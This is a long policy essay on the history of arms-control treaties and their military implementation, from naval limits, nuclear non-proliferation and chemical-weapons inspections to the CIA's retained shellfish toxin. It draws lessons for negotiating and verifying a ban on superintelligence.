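The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a weapon that the great powers valued. Battleships were the main measure of naval strength, and the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a building race that none of them wanted to pay for. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's large warships at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at 1.75 each. The parties scrapped ships, some of them still under construction, and mostly stopped building new ones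 for ten years.

Japan's negotiators wanted 70 percent of the American figure but accepted 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Japan would accept 60 percent, an early example of an intelligence agency shaping an arms treaty. Britain, which had long had the world's strongest navy, formally accepted equality with the United States.

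The treaty had no inspectors because its signatories hardly needed them. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but small violations didn't matter much. The limits applied to the navies themselves and held down battleship building for over a decade, although spending on other arms continued.

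Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits stopped applying to it at the end of 1936. Many of its naval officers had resented the unequal ratio from the start, and by the 1930s the military had much more power over the government. An unequal limit can work, but it gives the weaker side a grievance that may outlast its reasons for agreeing. The comparison is also discouraging for an AI ban because breaking the naval treaty took years and a shipyard, whereas a covert AI program might need only a year and an ordinary building.

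### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the most unequal of the three. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear materials. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

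Many countries had more to gain from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than its terms suggest. A state that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons could expect its neighbors to do the same, and American and Soviet allies already had a nuclear power protecting them. The superpowers also had their own reasons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes Cold War arms control as partly a joint effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance.

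States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear work takes place in a few specialized plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would learn much about the army. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspecting a data center would be more awkward, because a bank and an air force may use the same chips on the same day.

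The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds armed forces. More than 180 states have promised that their militaries will not have nuclear weapons, and nearly all have kept the promise. North Korea withdrew and built them, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept their own arsenals, and resentment over this has grown. The treaty's 2026 review conference failed to agree on a final document, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts.

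The United States and China might find a similar bargain attractive for AI, since both would like to keep other countries out and it would leave their own programs running. A ban on superintelligence has an advantage over the nuclear treaty because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. No state would have to dismantle an arsenal or watch five others keep theirs, and the limit would be zero for everyone. The compute cap is less equal, because it would freeze the leaders' models roughly where they are and stop everyone else from catching up.

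### Does a deal require parity?

In 2026, some policy experts in Washington drew a different lesson from this history. According to Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), they claim that every past two-country agreement on strategic arms came either when the countries were already roughly equal overall or after one of them decided that it could not win and should accept a disadvantage. Mahmood writes that American policymakers therefore want a lead over China of up to two years before they negotiate.

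The most detailed case for this comes from Chris McGuire, who worked on China and AI in the Biden White House and earlier on Russian arms control. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says that Beijing's main fear is falling further behind. At the two governments' AI talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He also says that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. He proposes closing the loopholes in the export controls and widening the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China might then value even modest limits on American AI and would be afraid to cheat. By September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he still thought a deal extremely unlikely for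 now.

The historical claim is that states agree to limits either at parity or when the weaker side gives up hope of winning. If deals come at parity, the policy of widening the lead makes one less likely. The policy therefore depends on the second half of the claim, which is so loose that almost any unequal treaty can be read as confirming it, including the Washington Naval Treaty that Japan signed in 1922.

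The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Two-country treaties on strategic arms are nearly all American–Soviet or American–Russian, so the record is the history of a single relationship. Some agreements outside that set don't fit the claim. Britain, the leading naval power, accepted equality in 1922, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped much weaker states from developing the most important weapon of the age. Even the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. McGuire himself attributes that treaty to the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, which had frightened both governments. Fear of a common disaster appears to have led them to agree without parity.

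Equal numerical limits were still useful because they are easy to explain to a suspicious legislature, and later American–Soviet treaties generally relied on them. Governments could also accept them while pursuing ambitious aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage at once when it negotiated the 1972 limits on missile defenses.

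A wider lead would probably make China readier to sign, as McGuire says. In the earlier model of cheating, though, a lead also made the stronger state quicker to cheat. Daley similarly argues that a government that thinks its lead will become permanent has no reason to accept even monitoring. An American president might find the deal less attractive with a two-year lead than with an eight-month one.

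Beijing might also refuse on principle. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the United States has to widen its lead before slowing down. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. According to an article in Lawfare, military technology has usually spread quickly to every country able to build it, so a lead gained through export controls may not last long enough to use. Neither country would be under any limit while Washington waited for its lead to grow.

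The strongest opposing argument is about who would be ahead if the ban failed. In its account of two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party could use it to entrench its rule. Someone who accepts this will want a large lead in case the ban fails, whether or not the lead helps the negotiation.

Unequal rivals have some room for agreement. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are below that number, so none would have to make cuts, and the totals can be checked by satellite. Lewis wants the pledge mainly to gain time for talks. An AI equivalent would be a ceiling somewhat above today's largest training runs, which both governments could accept without giving up a model. It would be a weak limit,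 well above MIRI's cap, and the same efficiency gains would erode it. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests starting smaller still, by extending the rule on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the current dialogue as an arms negotiation. That may be sensible for talks about hackers and terrorists, but it doesn't help with a ban on superintelligence, which would limit what states may build whatever the talks are called.

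### Scoring superintelligence

How well superintelligence meets the five conditions depends on whether a government sees it as a weapon it could command or a danger nobody could control.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Battleships, 1922 | Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Superintelligence as a weapon | Superintelligence as a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest military value | Yes | No, but each navy kept a quota | No; five states kept theirs | No | Yes; nobody could use it |
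| Harm to the user | Slight | The cost of a race | Retaliation | A race, or an attack by rivals | Yes, directly |
| Few states needed | No | Yes, five | Few suppliers, many signers | Two at first | No; any careless builder is a threat |
| Cheap checking | Not much needed | Yes | Yes, at a few plants | Only for large data centers | The same, but states might accept more |
| Response in kind | Possible | Yes, by building | Yes, between nuclear powers | Weak if the winner is out of reach | Matters less |

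If superintelligence is treated as a weapon, it fails the condition that matters most. Fear of retaliation would also do less to restrain states. An army that broke the ban on gas in the Second World War risked gas attacks in return, which is one reason Germany did not use gas against enemies who could retaliate. A state that secretly built an obedient superintelligence might be safe from any response, unless its rival's nuclear weapons still deterred it, as Fearon expects.

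The shared-danger reading improves most of the scores but worsens the one for how many countries a ban needs. A distant third country with a clumsy project can be ignored for a while if the worry is conquest, but that project may be the most dangerous of all if the worry is loss of control. A ban would then need every country that could get enough chips, though fewer of them would want to build. Checking would be no easier technically, but a government that thought a secret project suicidal would have less need of near-certain detection and might let inspectors see more.

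Both readings have supporters close to government. Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls the two countries the only AI superpowers and imagines a misaligned system causing grievous harm to humanity. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has described loss of control as a concern the two governments share and urged them to discuss slowing down. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. That fear could push Beijing toward limits, but it could equally lead to tighter control of AI at home while the race abroad continues. McGuire thinks Chinese policy still follows the weapon reading, and the White House's talk of a race fits that reading too.

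A government can also judge its own project more favorably than a rival's. American officials might think a Chinese project reckless and their own well guarded, while Chinese officials thought the reverse. Each government would then support a ban on the other's work but see little need for one on its own. Nuclear powers have long trusted their own custody of the bomb while worrying about everyone else's. To change this, scientists would have to persuade each government that its own laboratory could lose control of its AI, and the engineers best placed to know about that risk would often be working there under secrecy rules.

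## How weapons treaties were carried out inside armed forces

A government that agrees to limit a weapon still has to make its own armed forces obey. Two treaties tested this by requiring armed forces to give up weapons they already owned and had trained to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from having chemical weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Under both treaties, armed forces destroyed nearly everything they had declared, but a few parties to the chemical convention secretly kept or made banned agents.

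### From signature to barracks

In Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them. That phrase rules out an exception many states had claimed when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare. They had reserved the right to reply in kind, so their armies kept gas and trained with it. The convention also has no national-security exemption, so it applies equally to secret laboratories and ordinary depots.

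The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless the owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine, industry or protection against gas, and holds types and amounts that fit that use. An army may therefore keep a little nerve agent to test its gas masks, but a warehouse full of it would be a violation. The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. A chemical missing from the schedules can still be an illegal weapon.

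Article VII requires each party to prohibit everyone on its territory from committing the same acts, with criminal penalties, and to prohibit its own citizens from committing them abroad. In the United States, the commitment passed through several levels of implementation before it reached military bases.

| Step | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | January 1993 | The government committed itself in principle |
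| Senate approval and ratification | April 1997 | The convention became binding on the United States |
| Implementation act | October 1998 | Congress made violations a crime and set rules for inspections |
| Executive Order 13128 | June 1999 | The president told federal departments how to carry out the convention |
| Pentagon directive | Current version June 2020 | The department set up reviews for all its arms control duties |
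| Air Force instruction | Current version March 2026 | Commanders got named officers, deadlines and drills |

Congress took almost 18 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force to pass the criminal law that forbids anyone to make or hold a chemical weapon. The law exempts federal agencies only for weapons awaiting destruction, a much narrower exemption than the Atomic Energy Act gives the agency that builds nuclear bombs. A law against superintelligence would not need even the narrow exemption, since no agency has a superintelligence to destroy.

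It is harder to know how well other countries have done this. The OPCW (2025) relies on states' own reports about their national laws, and some states reported less complete laws than they had reported in earlier years. When OPCW staff asked them about this, several corrected their answers. The OPCW attributed part of the confusion to poor record-keeping.

The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) requires all of the department's activities to be fully consistent with American arms control obligations. It applies to the armed services and the defense agencies, including the National Security Agency, but not to the CIA, which is outside the department. A treaty manager oversees each agreement and, where necessary, chairs a compliance review group with lawyers, policy officials and a representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A unit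 planning research, a test or an exercise that could reasonably raise doubts about compliance must get clearance first, and it must ask if it is unsure whether it needs clearance. The department also has to list its treaty costs separately in the budget so that Congress can see whether compliance is being funded.

Two features of this system would matter for AI. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment gives clearance but also oversees weapons purchases, and so has some reason to grant it. Questions about special access programs, which hold the department's most closely guarded secrets, go first to those programs' own central office and review group, whose chair then contacts the compliance group. A secret project to train a powerful model would probably take that route, where few outsiders could object.

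The services turn the directive into their own orders. The Department of the Navy's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2018) carries out an earlier version. The Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026) is the most detailed of these orders and also binds contractors and research laboratories. Treaty compliance officers report directly to the base commander. Someone must be reachable at all hours in case the OPCW announces an inspection, and headquarters must send a team of specialists to the site within 12 hours of formal notice. The Air Force holds a practice inspection every two years and a timed one every three years, and team members take an exam every year. Weapons program managers must submit their plans for treaty review before each major milestone.

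For the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, commanders' only task under the same instruction is to supply information when headquarters requests it. Most of the staff work on chemical weapons seems to exist because foreign inspectors might arrive at short notice. Offices also outlast the treaties they serve. The March 2026 instruction still devotes about seven pages to New START, which had expired the month before.

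### Letting inspectors into a secret site

The convention's most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere in a party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it finds frivolous only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may not come from the accusing or accused state, but the accuser can send an observer.

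The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the treaty's rules for these inspections. The host state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team lands. It can dispute the boundary of the site and negotiate for days, but it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Meanwhile, the host and later the inspectors log and film vehicles leaving the site.

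Once inside, the team works under "managed access", a compromise between checking for weapons and keeping military secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products. It may ask inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can also take whatever measures national security requires, but may not use that right to hide a violation. If it restricts access to an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there violates the treaty, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway.

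This works for chemistry because the test can be narrow. A swab that finds no nerve agent on a shell reveals nothing about the radar in the next room. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states accept this kind of inspection most easily because it reveals compliance and little else. Even so, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), specially trained teams help bases and contractors prepare for foreign inspectors, and the National Security Agency advises on protecting information. Agencies responsible for keeping secrets therefore have a recognized role in carrying out a treaty, which gives them some say over how much inspectors see.

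Congress went further when it wrote the convention into American law. A section of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility if he determines that it may threaten national security interests. Negotiators had kept such an exemption out of the convention, so the United States would break its treaty duty by using this power, and domestic law would be no excuse. The inspectors would still be kept out, however. Senators asked to approve a ban on superintelligence would very likely want the same clause.

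Through 2021, no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in August 2001. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

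Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and the host has days to clean up. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state looks innocent. The accused state can also request an inspection of the accuser. No government has used the right, so it has never exposed a violation, but it has had some effect, since the US Air Force still rehearses for such inspections.

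### Destroying the stockpiles

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare where its chemical weapons are and how many it has. It must also declare any chemical weapons plant it has had since 1946, and any laboratory or test site built mainly to develop such weapons. Inspectors then check the declaration on site. After that, the army may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. The army has 90 days to close its production plants and ten years to destroy the weapons, at its government's expense.

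The United States declared nearly 30,000 metric tons of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. These two stockpiles made up almost all of the 72,304 metric tons whose destruction the OPCW (2023) had verified by July 7, 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky. Russia had finished in 2017.

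The United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-year deadline, which fell in 2007, and had still not destroyed its whole stockpile when the longest extension the convention allows ran out in 2012. Much of the delay came from the search for a safe method of destruction, because residents near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed burning nerve agent and mustard gas. The convention requires states to put safety first. Other members responded with extra reporting and visits instead of penalties. This was sensible, since inspectors could watch the stock shrink every year and nobody thought the Army was trying to keep it.

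The US Army no longer valued these weapons. Generals had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional bombs for the same purposes, and the leaking shells endangered their own bases. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, called the stockpile "obsolete" and reported that its destruction took more than 30 years, so the work began before the convention took effect. Congress had ordered the Army in 1985 to destroy most of the stockpile, at a time when the Reagan administration planned to replace the old shells with a newer design. The convention's larger effect was to rule out that replacement and any other new chemical weapons. The destruction program also gave part of the Army and its contractors money and jobs for finishing the task.

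### Syria and Russia

A declaration covers only what a state admits to. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

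Syria's forces committed these violations while the country was a party to the convention and OPCW staff were still asking about gaps in its declaration. The government denied the violations. The convention does not allow members to be expelled, so the other members could do little more than suspend Syria's right to vote, which they did in 2021. The OPCW gained fuller access to Syrian sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

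Russia's army destroyed its declared chemical weapons under inspection. Just over five months after the OPCW confirmed that it had finished, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the finding. British prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Russia denied any part in the attack. It had never declared a Novichok program, and the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals did not list these agents at the time.

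Novichoks were still illegal weapons under the purpose-based definition, but a change adding them to the schedule of the most dangerous chemicals took effect only in June 2020. Two months later, a related agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A ban on superintelligence with a general prohibition and a numerical cap would work in much the same way. Inspectors would check the cap, and the general prohibition would make a dangerous system illegal even if its builders had stayed below the cap. But as in Salisbury, the prohibition might help only in assigning blame afterward.

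Assad's forces were fighting for survival, and gas was useful against people in besieged towns who mostly lacked masks and could not retaliate with gas. The GRU needed only enough to kill one person. A stock of 40,000 metric tons requires depots, guards and rail lines, but a few grams of nerve agent fit in a perfume bottle, which is how the Salisbury poisoners carried it. The convention has done much better at stopping armies from preparing for gas warfare than at stopping a secret service from keeping a small supply.

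The Chemical Weapons Convention has not fully restrained Russian soldiers at war. In 2024 the United States accused them of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW has separately found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from Ukrainian trenches.

### Foreign inspectors at the missile factory

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The U.S. Senate approved it on May 27, 1988, and it took effect on June 1. It required both countries to eliminate all the missiles it covered. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) reports that they had eliminated 2,692 missiles by May 1991, just inside the three-year deadline. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 of these as American and 1,846 as Soviet.

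In January 1988, before the Senate had voted on the INF Treaty, Reagan ordered the secretary of defense to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), by the agency's official historian, describes its early years. The first 40 or so officers and sergeants arrived in February. Planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones.

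From July 1, teams of ten Americans had 60 days to visit 130 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams visited 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. On these first visits, inspectors checked the numbers each side had declared. On later ones, they watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, and returned to old sites at short notice. The two countries had the right to carry out more than 340 inspections in the first year. By comparison, five challenge inspections took place in 1987 under a 1986 agreement that let 35 states observe one another's large military exercises.

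The strictest arrangement applied to two factories. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, where workers had assembled SS-20 missiles, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived in Magna, Utah, near a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They could watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years, and the Federation of American Scientists describes them checking vehicles leaving the plants. Inspectors were posted at Votkinsk because it still made a long-range missile that was legal under the treaty but had a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20, and they could not tell the two apart by satellite.

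A government that sent spies to the other side's missile bases in 1987 was inviting its officers in a year later, and both militaries took this seriously as a security problem. The FBI's director chose the American agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Even so, the armed forces cooperated. Several things helped:

- Both leaders wanted the treaty and gave clear orders.
- Each country kept long-range missiles, submarines and bombers that could reach most of the same targets.
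- A limit of zero was easy to check, because a single forbidden missile anywhere was a violation.
- The inspectors came from the services that had lost the weapons. Some of the Americans had recently commanded Pershing II battalions or cruise missile units.

Treaty compliance also became a career for some people. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that officers and defense workers on both sides had grown up together in the job and formed lasting friendships, and that some interpreters and inspectors had married. George Connell, a Marine colonel who was among the first commanders of the American site at Votkinsk, later ran a company's work on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. People who built careers on a treaty are bound to speak well of it, and an article about friendship is less likely to include officers who resented losing their missiles. Still, a military that promotes people for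 carrying out a treaty plausibly gains insiders who want it to last.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In July 2014 the United States first alleged that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The dispute eventually ended the treaty. The inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the missile even if they had stayed, since a different company designed and built it, and short-notice inspections of old INF sites might not have found it either.

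The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) reduced long-range nuclear forces without abolishing them. START I, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each, counted under agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010 by the United States and Russia, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both militaries met each set of limits on time. New START inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. These limits were easier for the armed forces to accept than a ban because they gave up weapons they could spare and kept their main mission.

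### What carries over to AI

These treaties bound armed forces in peacetime, at some of their most secret sites. Much of the system for carrying them out would work for a ban on superintelligence with little change. The Pentagon directive covers future arms control agreements as well as current ones. If the government classed the ban as one, a laboratory unsure whether its training run was legal would already have to ask before starting. The Air Force could make its compliance officers responsible for large clusters of chips as well.

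The hardest part of these treaties to copy is the evidence of compliance. Soldiers could cut up an SS-20 missile, and inspectors could count the pieces. A ban on superintelligence forbids something nobody has built, so there would be no stock to declare or destroy in front of witnesses. Governments could count chips instead, but the armed forces would keep those chips for permitted work, such as analyzing satellite pictures, and could later use them to train a forbidden model, whereas burned nerve agent can't be used again. Inspectors would need to watch every large military data center for as long as the ban lasted, which is closer to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk than to a visit to a destruction plant.

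The timetable for challenge inspections also doesn't work for software. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours of delay after the team lands, a host can have up to five days before inspectors get inside. Nerve agent can leave traces in soil and on walls that survive a hurried cleanup, but an operator could delete a model in minutes. The rules for securing a site also exempt departing people and personal cars from inspection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so someone could carry it out on a drive that fits in a shirt pocket.

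Managed access has a similar gap. The chemical convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off, which barely hinders inspectors looking for chemicals, but in an AI inspection the computers are the evidence. Daley proposes using narrower evidence. Operators would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories before asking to visit. Cryptographic proofs from the chips might also show how their owner had used them without disclosing the training method. This would work like the cover over a New START warhead, but both governments would have to trust the chip design, and a hidden cluster would produce no records.

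A weapon's military value is a greater obstacle than any of these. American generals gave up gas they no longer wanted, and both superpowers gave up missiles whose targets they could reach in other ways. Assad's forces and the GRU still found chemical weapons useful, and used them despite their governments' promises. A military that saw superintelligence as a decisive weapon would have no substitute for it.

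The On-Site Inspection Agency hired officers who had commanded the banned missiles, partly because they knew what to look for. An AI inspectorate could likewise employ engineers who had built the most advanced models, many of whom a ban would leave looking for work. Hiring them would give them a stake in the ban and leave fewer of them for a secret laboratory to recruit.

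## Agencies and governments that kept forbidden weapons programs

A state's promise to give up a weapon can fail from within in several ways. An agency may keep the weapon against its government's orders. A government may break its word and use an agency to hide the work. Or an agency may work close to the legal limit and rely on its own lawyers' judgment that it has not crossed the line. The history of biological weapons includes a well-documented case of each. These failures may need different remedies, because measures that make an agency obey its government may not stop a government that is itself cheating.

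### Nixon's order and the CIA's toxin

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons for the United States and confined research to defensive work such as immunization. No treaty required this. He had ordered the first review of the subject in over 15 years, which was overdue because policy had become unclear, according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which passed on the decision, was addressed to the director of the CIA, among others. On February 14, 1970, Nixon extended the order to toxins, poisons that living things produce, and told officials to destroy all stocks that defensive research did not need.

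The CIA had such a stock at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where it had paid the Army's laboratory since 1952 to develop and store germs and poisons for secret operations, under the code name MKNAOMI. *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the record of the Senate's Church Committee hearings in September 1975, reproduces a list of what the agency held there in 1970. The list includes 100 grams of anthrax bacteria, 50 grams of smallpox virus and just over 5 grams of shellfish toxin, a nerve poison that can kill in seconds. The toxin's only known operational use was in a suicide needle that Gary Powers carried but did not use when the Soviet Union shot down his spy plane in 1960.

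Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the CIA branch that ran the project, learned of Nixon's orders from the newspapers. He drafted a memo to the director, Richard Helms, proposing to get around them by moving the whole stock to a private company in Baltimore for $75,000 a year. Gordon's division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to send it. Gordon then told Fort Detrick that the project was over and the Army could dispose of the CIA's materials. By his account, a Fort Detrick employee telephoned some days later to ask whether the agency wanted its shellfish toxin back first. The employee he named denied handing over any toxin. Gordon consulted his project officer and a technical adviser, accepted the offer, and had the toxin locked in a freezer in a CIA storeroom in Washington. None of the three told their superiors.

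Gordon told the senators that the orders bound only the Defense Department and that shellfish toxin, as a chemical, fell outside a ban on biological weapons. Neither argument is convincing. His own memo had listed the poison under "toxins" and warned that the agency's stock might be destroyed. A second White House memorandum, also addressed to the CIA's director, covered toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as natural ones. Gordon said he had never seen it, and Helms thought its secret classification had probably kept it from reaching him. But the public announcement of February 14, which Gordon had read, also covered synthetic toxins. The more likely motive was that the poison had been slow and expensive to extract and nobody would be making more. Sayre Stevens, who ran the CIA's internal inquiry, said the staff "simply could not bear to have it destroyed."

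Helms and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, testified that they had agreed to obey Nixon's order and had told Gottlieb so in person. Karamessines said Gottlieb later reported that he had carried out the instructions. When Church asked Helms who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms said he had read it in the newspapers. Gordon said he had never received an order to find and destroy toxins, and the senators could not find a written one. Helms defended giving sensitive orders orally, but conceded that in hindsight he would have put this one in writing.

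The Army spent $15 million destroying its germ weapons, some of them in front of television cameras, and reported in November 1972 that the entire American stockpile was gone. About 11 grams remained, but the officials who wrote the report had no reason to doubt it. A government can therefore give a treaty's inspectors a false declaration that the officials making it believe is true.

The toxin came to light because two CIA directors told staff to report anything questionable in the agency's past. James Schlesinger gave the instruction in 1973, and his successor, William Colby, repeated it. In April 1975 an officer mentioned the arrangement with Fort Detrick. Colleagues who should have known about it at first led Stevens to think it was not very serious. On May 20, searchers found 11 grams of the toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in an 8-by-10-foot vault. This was about a third of all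 the shellfish toxin ever produced, and a CIA official estimated that it could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed. It was also twice the amount the agency owned on paper. A Pentagon lawyer thought, based on the labels, that all the toxin belonged to the CIA, but nobody could reconcile the inventories.

The consequences were mild. When Colby testified, he had enlarged the inspector general's staff and moved the branch out of the operations directorate, but he had not yet disciplined the one participant still working for him. The committee allowed the CIA to consider giving the toxin to medical researchers instead of destroying it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had taken effect that March, permitted this because it gave parties nine months to destroy forbidden stocks or put them to peaceful use. Church said that the country had been under an international commitment for five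 years, but for nearly all that time keeping the toxin violated only a president's order. According to the State Department's history of the decision, the Senate did not ratify the convention during Nixon's first term.

Helms called the episode "an aberration," according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He may have been right, but the CIA found the toxin through a tip, so its records are poor evidence that nothing similar had happened. Colby admitted to the senators that he could not rule out that another officer had put something aside.

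### South Korea's uranium experiments

The IAEA (2004) reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium in three experiments in January and February 2000, using lasers to separate out the isotope that can fuel a bomb. South Korea should have declared this work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had told inspectors that its laser research involved no nuclear material, and it had put off their request to take samples. It changed its account in August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a newer agreement that requires states to disclose more and gives inspectors access to more places.

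South Korea's government told the IAEA that it had not known about the experiments, which took place at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* partly supports this. It reports that KAERI said nothing to the science ministry until June 2004 and apparently thought such a small quantity would go unnoticed. However, a diplomat quoted in The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* said that KAERI's president, a senior government scientist, had authorized the work. According to Arms Control Today, South Korea had run a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s until the United States pressed it to stop.

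The small amounts suggest curiosity more than a plan to build a bomb. Some of the uranium reached 77 percent enrichment, close to weapons grade, but Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* puts the average at about 10 percent and the total at about 200 milligrams, less than a millionth of what a bomb needs. The IAEA found no sign that the experiments had continued, and its board expressed serious concern without sending the case to the UN Security Council. Nobody outside South Korea has established how high in the government the experiments were known about. South Korea was in breach whoever knew, but other governments need to know whether a ministry was careless or dishonest.

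### The Soviet germ weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons to deliver them. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was also one of the convention's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

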